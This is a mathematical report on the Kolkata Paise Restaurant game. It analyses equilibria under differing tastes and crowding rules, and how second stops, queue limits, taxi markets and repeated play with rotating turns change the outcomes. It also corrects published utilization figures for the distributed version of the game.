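Kastampolidou, Papalitsas and Andronikos (2022), in *The Distributed Kolkata Paise Restaurant Game*, describe the common ranking as "a bit too special and probably too restrictive". They let every customer have preferences of its own and keep only the assumption that any meal is better than none. (Their customers can also walk on to further restaurants, which makes a failed first choice less costly.)

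Different tastes do not change which outcomes are equilibria, as long as each agent values its least favourite meal more than half as much as its favourite. The proof then works for each agent separately, so the equilibria are still the N! outcomes with one agent at each restaurant, although these outcomes are no longer equally good.

Suppose agent 1 values the meals at restaurants A and B at 3 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 2 and 3. If agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at A, each gets the meal it likes less, worth 2. Neither will move, because sharing its favourite restaurant would give it only 1.5, so this is an equilibrium in which everybody eats. But it is Pareto inefficient, because both would get 3 if they swapped places, raising total welfare from 4 to 6.

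This cannot happen with a common ranking, because a swap then only transfers utility between the two agents. All N! assignments have the same welfare, u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N. The match between equilibrium and efficiency therefore depends on the common ranking. Utilization is 100% before and after the swap, so it does not reveal the failure. Even in such an equilibrium, every agent gets more than half of what its favourite meal is worth, so welfare is always more than half of the maximum.

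Opposed tastes also make it easier to reach an equilibrium. If each agent in the example goes to its favourite restaurant, both eat and get 3, so they reach the best equilibrium without communicating. If agents with a common ranking follow the same rule, they all go to the same restaurant. A common ranking therefore makes all the equilibria equally good in total but harder to reach.

### The none-served rule

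Under the none-served rule, the pure equilibria are the same N! assignments for any positive utilities, so the condition on utilities is unnecessary. An agent who leaves an efficient assignment joins an occupied restaurant and gets zero, which is less than even the lowest-ranked restaurant gives. In any other assignment, an agent in a crowd gets zero and would do better by moving to an empty restaurant.

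With meals worth 5 and 2, for example, the agent at the worse restaurant now stays there, because it would lose its 2 and gain nothing by joining the other agent. Their total welfare in equilibrium is 7 under the none-served rule and 5 under the original one. The harsher penalty for crowding improves the pure equilibria here because it removes the incentive to crowd.

Polenakis and colleagues define the game with the same utility U for every meal, so the condition u_N > u_1/2 would hold in any case. The difference between the rules matters when meals differ in value, because a result about the equilibria of ranked restaurants may then need this condition under the original rule but no condition under the none-served rule.

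### Nothing in the rules says who goes where

The agents still have to settle on one of the N! pure equilibria. With ten agents, each gets the best restaurant in a tenth of these equilibria and the worst in another tenth, so the agents prefer different equilibria. Because the rules treat all agents alike, any reason for agent 1 to choose the best restaurant is also a reason for the other nine to choose it.

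Collet and Korman consider only symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same probabilities, because players who cannot coordinate have no way to choose among the pure equilibria. This restriction is reasonable for anonymous agents who meet once, but less so for agents who meet daily, since a shared history can give them different roles even if they started out identical.

To find the symmetric equilibrium, let every agent go to restaurant k with probability p_k. The restaurant serves a meal unless all N agents stay away, so it serves 1 − (1 − p_k)^N meals on average. It has Np_k visitors on average, all with the same chance. A visitor's chance of a meal is the ratio of these two numbers, and its expected payoff is

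u_k [1 − (1 − p_k)^N] / (N p_k).

Agents randomize only among restaurants that give them the same expected payoff, so in equilibrium this expression has the same value, c, for every restaurant they ever visit. A restaurant they never visit must have a utility of at most c, since an agent who went there would be alone.

There is exactly one such equilibrium. As p_k rises, restaurant k becomes more crowded and the expression falls, so each value of c determines one probability for each restaurant. Raising c lowers these probabilities, and only one value of c makes them add up to 1. Ecologists call this result the ideal free distribution, and Collet and Korman take it from research on how animals spread over patches of food. Collet and Korman also point out that individuals don't have to randomize. If players meet in groups drawn at random from a large population, the right share of the population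 can simply go to the same site every time.

In the earlier example of two agents and meals worth 3 and 2, let p be the probability of the better restaurant. The equilibrium condition becomes

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2),

or 3 − 1.5p = 1 + p, which gives the familiar p = 0.8 and a welfare of 3.6 out of 5. One of the two restaurants stays empty in the 68% of cases in which the agents collide, so utilization is 1 − 0.68/2, or 0.66.

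*Pricing and Matching with Frictions* (Burdett, Shi and Wright, 2001) describes a similar pattern in markets where sellers with limited stock post prices and buyers then choose a seller. In the symmetric equilibrium the buyers randomize, so some sellers get more buyers than they can serve and others get fewer. These sellers can set their own prices, however, while the Paise Restaurants all charged the same. If the better restaurant in the example charged 1 more than the other, each meal would be worth 2 after the extra charge, and the agents would choose between the restaurants with equal probability. Utilization would rise from 0.66 to 0.75. Total welfare, including the extra payments to the restaurant, would rise from 3.6 to 3.75, although each agent's expected payoff would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

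### How much the ranking costs

The same gain would be available without prices if both agents ignored the ranking. If they choose between the restaurants with equal probability, they fill 75% of them on average and have a welfare of 3.75. But each agent has a reason to deviate. Against an opponent who chooses evenly, the better restaurant gives an agent 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and the worse one only 1.5. When both agents favour the better restaurant for this reason, they end up with less than if both had chosen evenly.

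For two agents, one can solve the equilibrium for any utilities. If the better meal is worth r times the other, with r between 1 and 2, each agent chooses the restaurant serving it with probability p = (2r − 1)/(r + 1), and expected welfare is 3r/(r + 1)² of the maximum.

| Value of the better meal, relative to the worse | Probability of choosing it | Utilization | Welfare, out of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
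| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 72% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 66% | 72% |
| 1.75 | 0.91 | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 67% |

Utilization falls faster than welfare because the meals that go uneaten are mostly the less valuable ones.

Ranking lowers utilization for any number of agents, because utilization is highest when agents choose every restaurant with the same probability. In equilibrium, they do so only if all restaurants offer the same utility. Otherwise, a better restaurant must be more crowded, or agents would prefer it to the others.

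The effect on welfare is less obvious, because agents who favour the better restaurants at least eat better meals. But as long as every restaurant has some chance of a visitor, equilibrium welfare cannot exceed that of uniform choice. To see this, rearrange the equilibrium condition as

u_k = c · N p_k / [1 − (1 − p_k)^N].

The fraction on the right is a convex function of p_k, so its average over the restaurants is at least its value at the average probability, 1/N. That value is 1/f, where f is utilization under uniform choice. The average utility is therefore at least c/f, which means c is at most f times the average utility. That product is the utility an agent would expect if everyone chose uniformly.

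For a large population, the loss of welfare can be small. Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Solving the equilibrium numerically for large N gives an average of about 1.77 visitors at the best restaurants and 0.13 at the worst, so the worst are empty on 88% of days. Utilization is about 59%, compared with 63% for uniform choice, and welfare is 62.6% of the maximum, compared with 63.2%. About four fewer agents in every hundred eat than under uniform choice, but those who eat get better food on average, which makes up for most of the loss.

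The bound on welfare can fail when some restaurants never get a visitor. In the two-agent game, this happens when the better meal is worth at least twice the other and both agents always choose it. If the better meal is worth more than three times the other, their welfare exceeds that of uniform choice, because the meal they forgo is worth relatively little.

When u_N exceeds u_1/2, all pure equilibria are efficient, but with three or more agents, those who randomize may still leave a restaurant permanently empty. Suppose three agents choose among meals worth 10, 10 and 5.6. If each chooses between the two best restaurants with equal probability, each has a 7/12 chance of eating and expects 5.83, which is more than the 5.6 it could get for certain at the third. The third restaurant therefore stays empty, although one agent goes there in every pure equilibrium.

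### Sharing meals and spreading out

The penalty for crowding also affects how agents randomize. Under the none-served rule, an agent at restaurant k eats only if the other N − 1 agents stay away, so the equilibrium condition is u_k(1 − p_k)^(N−1) = constant. Collet and Korman solve it explicitly. If agents visit the best W restaurants, then

p_k = 1 − α / u_k^(1/(N−1)),

where α is W − 1 divided by the sum of u_k^(−1/(N−1)) over those restaurants. With two agents and utilities of 3 and 2, α is 1.2, and an agent goes to the better restaurant with probability 0.6, down from 0.8 under the original rule.

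Collet and Korman measure the result by coverage, the total value of all sites that get at least one visitor. In the restaurant game, this equals welfare under the original rule, where each visited restaurant serves one meal. They prove that the probabilities agents choose under the none-served rule give the highest coverage possible when all agents use the same probabilities. No other rule that depends only on the number of visitors achieves this for all utilities, not even one that penalizes crowding more heavily.

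An agent adds u_k to coverage if it goes to an empty restaurant and nothing if it goes to an occupied one. Under the none-served rule these are also its own payoffs, so its interests match the group's. Under the original rule, an agent that goes to an occupied restaurant still has a chance at a meal that somebody else would have eaten, and this extra incentive draws too many agents to the good restaurants.

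In the example, coverage is 3.8 when p is 0.6, compared with 3.75 for even choice and 3.6 for the equilibrium under the original rule. But the none-served rule wastes the meals at crowded restaurants. The agents choose different restaurants only 48% of the time, so the meals they eat are worth 2.4 on average. This loss is larger than the gain from spreading the agents out in the best way, so the rule would help diners only if someone else ate the wasted meals. Collet and Korman's result therefore applies to situations in which the group benefits from a visit even if the visitors get no reward, as a society may benefit from a discovery that two scientists made at the same time.

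### Agents who revise one at a time

Agents can reach an efficient assignment without anyone directing them if they take turns revising their choices. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium. The result covers the restaurant game because an agent's payoff depends only on which restaurant it chooses and how many others go there.

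The proof uses a potential function, a single number that rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. With n_k agents at restaurant k, the potential here is

Φ = Σ u_k (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n_k),

summed over all restaurants with a visitor. When an agent leaves restaurant j, the last term for that restaurant, u_j/n_j, disappears. When the agent arrives at restaurant k, a new term, u_k/(n_k + 1), appears. The first of these numbers is what the agent expected before the move, and the second is what it expects afterwards. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's own payoff.

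If agents revise their choices one at a time, and each moves only when it gains, Φ rises with every move. There are finitely many outcomes, so the moves must eventually stop. They stop only when no agent can gain by moving, which is a pure equilibrium. If u_N exceeds u_1/2, that equilibrium is an efficient assignment.

Suppose three agents all start at the best of three restaurants, whose meals are worth 6, 5 and 4. Each agent expects 2, and Φ is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11. One agent moves to the second restaurant and now gets 5, a gain of 3, and Φ rises to 14. The two who remain each expect 3. One of them moves to the third restaurant for a meal worth 4, and Φ rises to 15. Everyone now eats, and nobody can gain by moving.

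The potential Φ differs from welfare. With meals worth 5 and 2, Φ is 7.5 when both agents are at the better restaurant and 7 when they are apart, while welfare is 5 and 7. Agents who revise their choices one at a time therefore end up together at the better restaurant, where welfare is lower. The potential function guarantees that they will reach an equilibrium, but the condition on utilities is needed to make that equilibrium efficient.

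When the condition holds, the process is also fast if each agent moves to its best option at that moment, which is always the best restaurant that no other agent occupies. The agent then stays alone there, because agents who revise later also avoid occupied restaurants. Once every agent has had one turn, all are at different restaurants. A thousand agents therefore need at most a thousand moves to reach an outcome that random choice would practically never produce.

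In the actual game, everyone chooses simultaneously, and the same reasoning can fail. Suppose the three agents all start at the best restaurant and each responds to where the others were the day before. The best unoccupied restaurant is the second, so all three go there. The next day the best restaurant is empty, so all three return to it. They keep alternating between these two restaurants and never try the third, and only one agent eats each day.

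## The common starting point and the lack of a second chance

In the standard game, an agent who loses the draw at one restaurant goes hungry, even if the restaurant next door is empty. *The Distributed Kolkata Paise Restaurant Game*, by Kastampolidou and colleagues, traces this rule to three assumptions about geography that earlier work had left unstated:

- All agents start from the same place.
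- Every restaurant is close enough to that place for any agent to walk there, eat and get back to work on time.
- Every restaurant is so far from every other that an agent who fails at one has no time to try a second.

### The circular city

Together, these assumptions imply that the agents all work near the centre of a rough circle and the restaurants stand around its edge, like the corners of a regular polygon. No two restaurants can be close together, because an agent who failed at one could then try the other. Kastampolidou and colleagues call this layout "highly unlikely to be observed in practice". They see no reason why restaurants should be spaced so regularly, and think a random scatter across the city is more plausible.

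A rough calculation made for this report shows how exact the walking time must be to rule out a second try when there are many restaurants. Suppose the labourers can spend 30 minutes of their break walking, and 1,000 restaurants are evenly spaced on a circle 15 minutes from their workplace. Neighbouring restaurants are then less than six seconds apart. Anyone with six seconds to spare could try two of them, so the walk to one and back must take almost all of the 30 minutes. The limit is even tighter for restaurants near the workplace. If two of them were within seven and a half minutes of it, a labourer could visit both and be back within the 30 minutes, so at most one restaurant can be that close.

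The objection to the map is a good one, but the rule can survive without the map. The rule requires only that a second attempt take too long, and walking is only part of that time. If a labourer has to wait ten minutes at the counter to find out whether he will eat, he may have no time left even for the restaurant next door. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) justifies the rule simply by a strict lunch hour, which allows each agent one choice a day. *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game*, an earlier version of the article by Kastampolidou and colleagues, mentions another possible reason, that labourers may lack the means to travel to a different area.

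Agents share a starting point so that walking distance doesn't give them different rankings of the restaurants. If they start from different places, the same meal is worth less to those who have further to walk. Suppose two restaurants serve meals worth 3 and 2, one agent works next door to each, and walking to the other restaurant reduces a meal's value by 1.5. The agent beside the worse restaurant then values the better one at only 1.5, so both agents prefer to eat next door and avoid each other without coordinating.

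One can also drop the assumption that agents can reach every restaurant. Sinha and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, placed the restaurants on a grid before Kastampolidou and colleagues, who believed that they were the first to focus on the game's spatial setting. In the 2019 model, an agent who leaves a restaurant can go the next day only to one of its neighbours (four on a flat grid, six on a three-dimensional one and two on a line). The agents follow rules that make them leave crowded restaurants. On the flat and three-dimensional grids, utilization approaches 1 as the agents become more reluctant to move, just as it does when they can go anywhere, but it also takes longer to settle. On a line, it reaches 1 however reluctant they are, as long as they move at all. Agents who can reach only neighbouring restaurants can therefore spread out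 over many days. But they still make only one stop a day, so the model keeps the assumption that matters most for equilibrium.

### What a second stop does to equilibrium

The standard game's pure equilibria are the efficient assignments if the worst meal is worth more than half as much as the best. That result depends on the lack of a second chance, as this report's own calculation below shows.

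Suppose an agent who loses the draw at its first restaurant can go on to a second one at a cost of c, measured in the same units as the utilities. The cost might be the pay that a labourer loses by returning late. Start from an efficient assignment, and consider the agent assigned to restaurant k. It could try restaurant 1 first and keep restaurant k in reserve. At restaurant 1 it meets one other agent and wins the draw half the time. If it loses, it walks back to restaurant k, which is still empty because everyone else has already eaten elsewhere. It therefore expects

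u_1/2 + (u_k − c)/2.

This is more than the u_k it would get by going straight to its own restaurant whenever c is less than u_1 − u_k. The agent at the worst restaurant has the most to gain, so efficient assignments are equilibria only if

c ≥ u_1 − u_N.

If the second stop is free and the agents rank the restaurants strictly, no efficient assignment is an equilibrium, because the agent at the worst restaurant can always try the best one at no risk. In the standard game, the risk of going hungry deters that agent from doing so.

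The condition also shows that the efficient assignments can remain in equilibrium without the standard game's ban on second chances. A second stop only has to cost at least as much as the difference in value between the best meal and the worst. With meals worth 3 and 2, a cost of 1 is enough to keep both agents at their own restaurants, though an agent left hungry would still gain from a second stop for a meal worth 2. If all meals are equally good, even a free second stop leaves the efficient assignments in equilibrium, since nobody has a better restaurant to try.

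When the second stop costs less than that, all the agents may still eat. Suppose again that there are two agents and the meals are worth 3 and 2, but the second stop is free. Each agent does best by trying the better restaurant first, whatever the other does. The loser of the draw then goes to the worse restaurant, which is empty. Both agents eat every day, each expects 2.5, and their total welfare is 5, the highest possible. Without a second chance, their mixed equilibrium gives them a total of only 3.6. If the second stop has a cost c below 1, they behave the same way and their welfare is 5 − c, which is still above 4. The second chance here makes up for the agents' lack of coordination and gives both the same expected payoff.

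This works less well with three agents. Suppose the meals are worth 6, 5 and 4, the second stop is free, and each agent decides on both stops in advance. There is then no pure equilibrium at all:

- If the agents start at three different restaurants, the one at the worst gains by trying the best first. It then expects 6/2 + 4/2 = 5 instead of 4.
- If all three start at the best restaurant, at least two of them must have the same second stop or one that is useless, so somebody sometimes goes hungry. The average payoff is then below 5, and an agent who expects less than 5 can get exactly 5 by going straight to the second-best restaurant. If all three start at another restaurant, any of them can get 6 by going straight to the best.
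- If two start at the best restaurant and one at the second-best, the loser of the draw can go to the third. The lone agent gets 5, but it can join the other two at the best restaurant and keep the second-best in reserve, which gives it 6/3 + 5 × 2/3, or about 5.33. In every other arrangement of two agents together and one alone, somebody can also gain by starting elsewhere.

When agents can try a second restaurant, an agent's payoff also depends on where those who lose the draw at other restaurants go next, so Rosenthal's theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium.

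If agents could make more stops, they could all eat by working down the ranking from best to worst. One agent would eat at each restaurant, but with 1,000 agents, the last would have to make 1,000 stops. Agents would also have a reason to abandon this plan, since anyone who went straight to the second-best restaurant while the others crowded into the best could be certain of a meal there.

### Scattered restaurants and personal routes

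Kastampolidou and colleagues base their version of the game on the idea that second chances are normal. The n restaurants are scattered at random over the city, with every location equally likely. The agents may all start in one small area or be scattered too. They know where the restaurants are, but not where the other agents start. Each restaurant still serves one agent a day.

Agents no longer share a ranking. Each assigns a cost to every leg of a possible walk, based on its own preferences and the distances on the map. If two restaurants are equally far away, for instance, the leg to the one the agent prefers gets the lower cost. Agents may also differ in how they weigh distance against taste.

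Each agent then looks for the cheapest round trip that passes through every restaurant once and returns to its starting point. This is the travelling-salesman problem, a famous puzzle for which no fast exact method is known. The agents therefore use approximate methods, which, according to the article, can handle thousands of places in 30 to 40 seconds and find a route within 3 to 5% of the best. The day's play follows the route:

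1. Each agent goes to the first restaurant on its route. If it gets a meal, it returns to work.
2. If it does not, it goes on to the next restaurant on the route, and so on until it eats or has made m stops, the most that its lunch break allows.
3. The next day, an agent who has eaten goes straight back to the restaurant that served it, even if that was its second or third stop.
4. An agent who has not eaten learns which restaurants stayed empty all day, and plans a new route through those alone.

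When m = 1, this reduces to a game in which each agent makes one stop a day. Agents who ate return to the same restaurant, and the others try the restaurants left empty.

Kastampolidou and colleagues argue that further stops are feasible by dividing the city into n regions of equal area, each containing one restaurant on average. If the regions are squares, two restaurants in adjacent squares are at most two diagonals apart, and the diagonals shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In a city three kilometres across with 1,000 restaurants, two diagonals are about 270 metres, or about three minutes' walk.

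The argument treats an average of one restaurant per region as if each region had exactly one. Restaurants scattered at random are distributed among regions in the same way that agents choosing at random are distributed among restaurants, so about 37% of the regions contain none and others contain several. The stated distance therefore does not hold for every restaurant and its nearest neighbour, but neighbours get closer on average as n grows, and many restaurants will be only a short walk from another.

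A more serious problem is that the game keeps one of the three assumptions it was meant to remove. In the earlier version, any agent can have lunch at any restaurant and get back in time, wherever it starts. The argument there is that a break long enough for the furthest restaurant leaves time to stop at others near it. But an agent whose first choice is the furthest restaurant may have no time to spare when it gets there, just as on the edge of the circle.

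The mathematics also depends on the agents' routes differing. Kastampolidou and colleagues assume that each agent is equally likely to have any of the n! possible routes. This is reasonable if tastes vary widely and matter a lot, but much less so if distance dominates. Suppose all agents start from the same place and care only about distance. If there is only one shortest round trip, they all find it and can differ only in the direction they walk it. With two stops each, they would visit at most four restaurants between them, however many the city has.

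The route itself is poorly suited to a short lunch break. The shortest trip through 1,000 restaurants may not start with the two or three that suit an agent best, and its length is the same in either direction, so the solution doesn't determine which restaurant comes first. An agent with time for only three stops would do better to plan a three-stop trip.

### The published utilization

For large n, Kastampolidou and colleagues give the utilization on day t as

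f_t = 1 − e^(−tm).

With m stops, utilization on the first day is 1 − e^(−m). This gives 0.632 for one stop, the same as for random choice, 0.865 for two and 0.950 for three. Utilization then rises quickly towards 1 on later days. In their example of a billion agents with three stops each, they report that 95% eat on the first day and that every restaurant is in use by the end of the fourth. By their formula, though, about 6,100 of the billion agents would still be hungry then.

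These figures are too high for the game as its authors define it. The error is in the proof of the main theorem, which needs the probability that a restaurant is still empty at the end of the day. The proof takes this to be the probability that the restaurant is not among the first m places on any agent's route. For the first day, that gives

(1 − m/n)^n,

which approaches e^(−m) as n grows. But an agent who eats at its first stop goes back to work and never reaches its second. A restaurant can therefore be the second stop on several routes and still get no visitor. The formula counts visits from people who have already had lunch.

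### Three agents with two stops

The smallest case that shows the error has three agents, three restaurants and two stops. The calculations that follow are made here. Each agent has six possible routes, so there are 216 equally likely combinations. One can group them by where the agents go first:

- With probability 2/9, the agents start at three different restaurants. Everyone eats and no restaurant stays empty.
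- With probability 2/3, two agents start at one restaurant and the third starts at another. The agent who loses the draw has one stop left, and it is equally likely to go to the restaurant that has already served someone or to the empty one. Half the time, one restaurant stays empty.
- With probability 1/9, all three start at the same restaurant. The two losers each go to one of the other two restaurants. Half the time they choose the same one, and the other stays empty.

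The expected number of empty restaurants is therefore

(2/3)(1/2) + (1/9)(1/2) = 7/18.

The theorem gives only 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9. Of the 216 combinations, 84 leave a restaurant empty, but the theorem counts only the 24 in which some restaurant comes last on all three routes. True utilization is 47/54 (0.870), while the theorem gives 26/27 (0.963).

### Many agents with several stops

The same correction works for a large population. Let v be the share of restaurants that are still empty after some number of stops. Since there are as many agents as restaurants, v is also the share of agents who have not yet eaten. At the next stop, these agents spread at random over all the restaurants, full and empty alike, because their routes do not tell them which are which. Each restaurant gets v visitors on average, so an empty one stays empty with probability e^(−v). The new share of empty restaurants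 is

v′ = v e^(−v).

The first stop reduces v from 1 to e^(−1), or 0.368, as in the ordinary game. The second stop reduces it to 0.368 × e^(−0.368), or 0.255, and the third to 0.197. First-day utilization is thus 0.745 with two stops and 0.803 with three.

| Stops per day | Published utilization | Corrected utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.803 |
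| 4 | 0.982 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

Extra stops soon become much less useful because, as more agents eat, the next restaurant on a hungry agent's route is more likely to have already served its only meal. Under the published formula, each further stop feeds 63% of the agents who are still hungry. Under the corrected formula, the second stop feeds 31% of them, the third 22% and the fourth 18%. Agents would need six stops to reach the utilization the article reports for two, and 18 to reach the utilization it reports for three.

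The gap narrows on later days. Agents who have eaten return to their restaurants, and the rest plan routes through the empty ones, so each day repeats the first with fewer agents and restaurants. With two stops, the share of hungry agents falls by about three quarters each day. Utilization is 0.935 on the second day and 0.983 on the third, while the published formula gives 0.982 and 0.998. Utilization still approaches 1, so the formula overstates how fast the agents reach an efficient assignment but is right that they reach one. In the example with a billion agents and three stops, about 1.5 million would still be hungry after four days.

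Second stops are therefore useful, but less so than the article reports. Polenakis and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the article on the distributed game, still cited it in June 2026 for its "superior utilization". Utilization is well above that of one random stop a day (0.745 compared with 0.632), but they do not mention any correction to the figures.

### What hungry agents can see

The published figures would be right for large n if agents who had lost a draw could see which restaurants were still empty and chose at random among those. After each stop there would be as many hungry agents as empty restaurants, so the next stop would repeat the original game on a smaller scale. A share 1/e of the empty restaurants would stay empty each time, so after m stops a share e^(−m) of all restaurants would be empty, as published.

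(For three agents, the match is not exact. With two stops and a view of the empty restaurants, the expected number left empty is 1/18, which is half of what the theorem gives.)

The article's rules exclude this reading. Each agent goes to the next restaurant on a route fixed in advance, and according to the proof, that restaurant may already be occupied. Agents learn only at the end of the day which restaurants stayed empty.

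With two stops, first-day utilization is 0.745 in the version without up-to-date information and 0.865 in the version with it. This gain is slightly larger than the one from adding the second stop without the information. Kastampolidou and colleagues suggest that their game could help with ambulances that arrive at an emergency department and find no free bed. An ambulance crew may be able to ask by radio which hospitals have beds, but a labourer on foot would usually have to walk to a restaurant to find out whether it can still serve him.

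### Whether agents would go back to the same place

In the distributed game, utilization reaches 1 because agents who have eaten return to the same restaurant. Kastampolidou and colleagues recognise that an agent may therefore have to keep eating at a restaurant it doesn't like much. They propose restarting the game after a fixed number of days so that agents can try for one they like more.

However, agents need not wait for a fresh start if the penalty for a second stop is as small as the article assumes. Suppose everyone has found a restaurant, but one agent prefers another. It can go there first, win a draw against the regular customer half the time, and if it loses, return to its own restaurant, where its place will still be free. The same deviation upsets the efficient assignments when all agents rank the restaurants the same way, and it works here unless every agent already eats at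 its favourite.

The displaced agent then has to look for a meal elsewhere. If several agents try this on the same day, displaced agents may choose the same restaurant or miss the restaurants that have become free. A utilization of 1 therefore requires agents to keep to the rule even when they would gain by breaking it. A second stop makes an empty restaurant easier to find, but it also makes agents less content to stay there.

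### Restaurants with limited queues

In the original article on the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, Chakrabarti and colleagues had already considered a limited kind of second chance. In their variant, agents arrive one after another, and each restaurant limits how many can queue. An agent who finds the queue full looks for another restaurant with room. Once everyone has joined a queue, each restaurant serves one person from its queue, and the rest go hungry.

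In a simulation of this variant with 1,024 agents over a million days, utilization is 1 when the limit is one. It drops to 0.68 when the limit is two, and as the limit rises further it approaches 0.63, the utilization under ordinary random choice.

With a limit of one, every agent is certain to end up with a restaurant to itself, because there is a place for everybody and an agent who arrives at an occupied restaurant has to move on. If agents search at random and do not keep track of where they have been, they visit about 7.5 restaurants each on average, and the last to arrive can expect to visit 1,024. A real lunch break is too short for that, so perfect utilization here depends on unlimited time to search.

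The sharp drop at a limit of two is easier to understand with a short calculation, made here. Let s be the average number of visits that a restaurant gets, including visits from agents who find the queue full and leave. For large N, the number of visits follows a Poisson distribution, so the restaurant has no visitor with probability e^(−s) and exactly one with probability s e^(−s). Otherwise, its queue is full with two agents. The average queue length is therefore

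2 − (2 + s)e^(−s).

The mean queue length must equal 1, because there is one agent per restaurant and every agent ends up in a queue. This gives s ≈ 1.146. The share of empty restaurants is e^(−1.146), or 0.318, so utilization is 0.682, which agrees with the simulation. The same method gives 0.641 for a limit of three and 0.634 for a limit of four.

A queue limit helps only the agents who are turned away, because they can still try another restaurant. With a limit of two, agents make only about 1.15 visits each, so few of them ever move on. The agents who go hungry are those who lose the draw in a queue of two, when it is too late to go elsewhere.

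Chakrabarti and colleagues treat the variant as a check on their other results. They conclude that the statistics are robust to queue limits, except when the limit is one. This conclusion is fair for queues but does not extend to second chances in general, because the two variants give a second chance to different agents. In the distributed game, the agents who lose a draw are the ones who move on, and even one further stop raises utilization from 0.632 to 0.745.

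### Vehicles for hire

Taxi drivers face a similar problem. They decide independently where to look for passengers, so several may head for the same passenger while other passengers wait elsewhere. *The Vehicle for Hire Problem* (Martin and Karaenke, 2017) generalizes the restaurant game to such markets. *Extending Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem to Dynamic Matching in Mobility Markets* (Martin, 2019) sets out a model of this kind in detail. Martin notes that taxis are idle about 25 to 50% of the time in most cities with data, though partly because there are too many of them.

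In her model, drivers replace agents and customers replace restaurants. Each driver can carry one customer, and each customer needs one driver. The customers are grouped into districts. A driver who arrives to find the intended customer already taken can pick up another in the same district at no cost. The model rules out driving to another district because that would take too much time and fuel. Allowing second chances only nearby is more plausible than allowing them everywhere or nowhere.

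Martin studies 1,000 drivers and 1,000 customers. In the version with larger districts, the customers are spread over 200 districts, with an average of five in each. If every driver picks a customer at random and drives to that customer's district, 83.0% of drivers find a passenger, compared with 63.2% when each customer is a separate destination. Random choice fills almost the same share of places, 82.5%, when every restaurant has exactly five. The results are similar because drivers can move freely within a district, which has the same effect as putting its customers in one place. The figure for districts is slightly higher because the number of customers varies between them, and those with more customers attract more drivers.

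Relocation also helps drivers who respond to past crowds. When drivers are more likely to leave a district the more overcrowded it was, Martin's simulations give 93.8% with the larger districts and 73.5% with single customers. If all the customers were in one district, every driver would find a customer, whatever rule the drivers followed.

The model also drops the common starting point, so the distance to a customer differs between drivers. In one version, a driver's valuation of a customer depends half on the fare, which is the same for every driver, and half on the distance. Suppose every driver heads for the customer it values most. With a fully common ranking and separate customers, all 1,000 drivers go to the same customer and only one (0.1%) succeeds. When distance counts for half, 7.7% succeed, because the drivers' favourites are spread over about 77 customers. With an average of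 five customers per district, the figure rises to 30.6%.

Different starting points therefore reduce crowding, but in this example much less than random choice would, because the best fares still attract drivers from all over the city. If fares did not matter and the drivers' rankings were independent, their favourites would be as widely spread as random choices, and 63.2% would succeed even without relocation. Martin concludes that coordination is easier when fares differ little or distances matter a lot, and recommends grouping customers who are near one another, for example at taxi stands.

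## Taking turns when the game is repeated

An efficient assignment feeds everyone, but somebody has to eat at the worst restaurant. If two agents settle at restaurants with meals worth 3 and 2, one gets 3 every day and the other gets 2, although the rules are the same for both. Agents who play every day can avoid this inequality by taking turns.

### The planner's queue

Ghosh and colleagues describe how a planner, or a dictator, could organize the turns. On the first evening the planner lines the agents up and sends the first in the queue to the best restaurant, the second to the second best, and so on. Each evening after that, every agent moves one place down the ranking, and the agent from the worst restaurant goes to the best. With three agents, the timetable looks like this:

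| Day | Best restaurant | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 |

Banerjee and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a cyclically fair norm. No two agents eat at the same restaurant on the same day, each agent eats at each of the N restaurants exactly once in the first N days, and the N-day schedule then repeats. Utilization is 1 from the start, and over a full cycle each agent's average payoff is the average utility of all the meals.

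With meals worth 3 and 2, that average is 2.5. Total welfare is 5 a day whether the agents alternate or each keep one restaurant, so alternating only divides it more evenly. When the best meal is worth more than twice the worst, alternating can also raise welfare, because self-interested agents would not accept a permanent assignment.

### Patience and threats

Whether agents keep to a rotation can depend on how much they care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, a meal worth 3 counts as 2.7 when it is a day away and 2.43 when it is two days away. δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another day, for example because a labourer still has his job.

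The usual solution for repeated games is a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating after any history of play, even one that would never occur if everyone followed the strategies. It excludes empty threats, which are punishments that the agents would not want to carry out when the time came.

With meals worth 3 and 2, alternation passes this test at any discount factor, even zero, because both efficient assignments are equilibria of the single-day game. If both agents follow the timetable whatever happens, deviating cannot improve an agent's future either. The same holds for any number of agents as long as the worst meal is worth more than half the best. Any timetable of efficient assignments is then subgame perfect without punishment, including one in which nobody ever changes restaurants. Rotation is therefore consistent with self-interest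 in the standard game, but so are less equal arrangements.

With meals worth 5 and 2, the agent at the worse restaurant could raise its expected payoff from 2 to 2.5 by joining the other. Suppose both agents respond to any such deviation by going to the better restaurant every day from then on. An agent whose turn it is at the worse restaurant compares the value of alternating,

2 + 5δ + 2δ² + 5δ³ + … = (2 + 5δ)/(1 − δ²),

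with the value of deviating and crowding for ever after,

2.5 + 2.5δ + 2.5δ² + … = 2.5/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second when 2 + 5δ ≥ 2.5(1 + δ), which means δ ≥ 0.2. The threat is credible because, once both agents go to the better restaurant every day, either would get only 2 by leaving.

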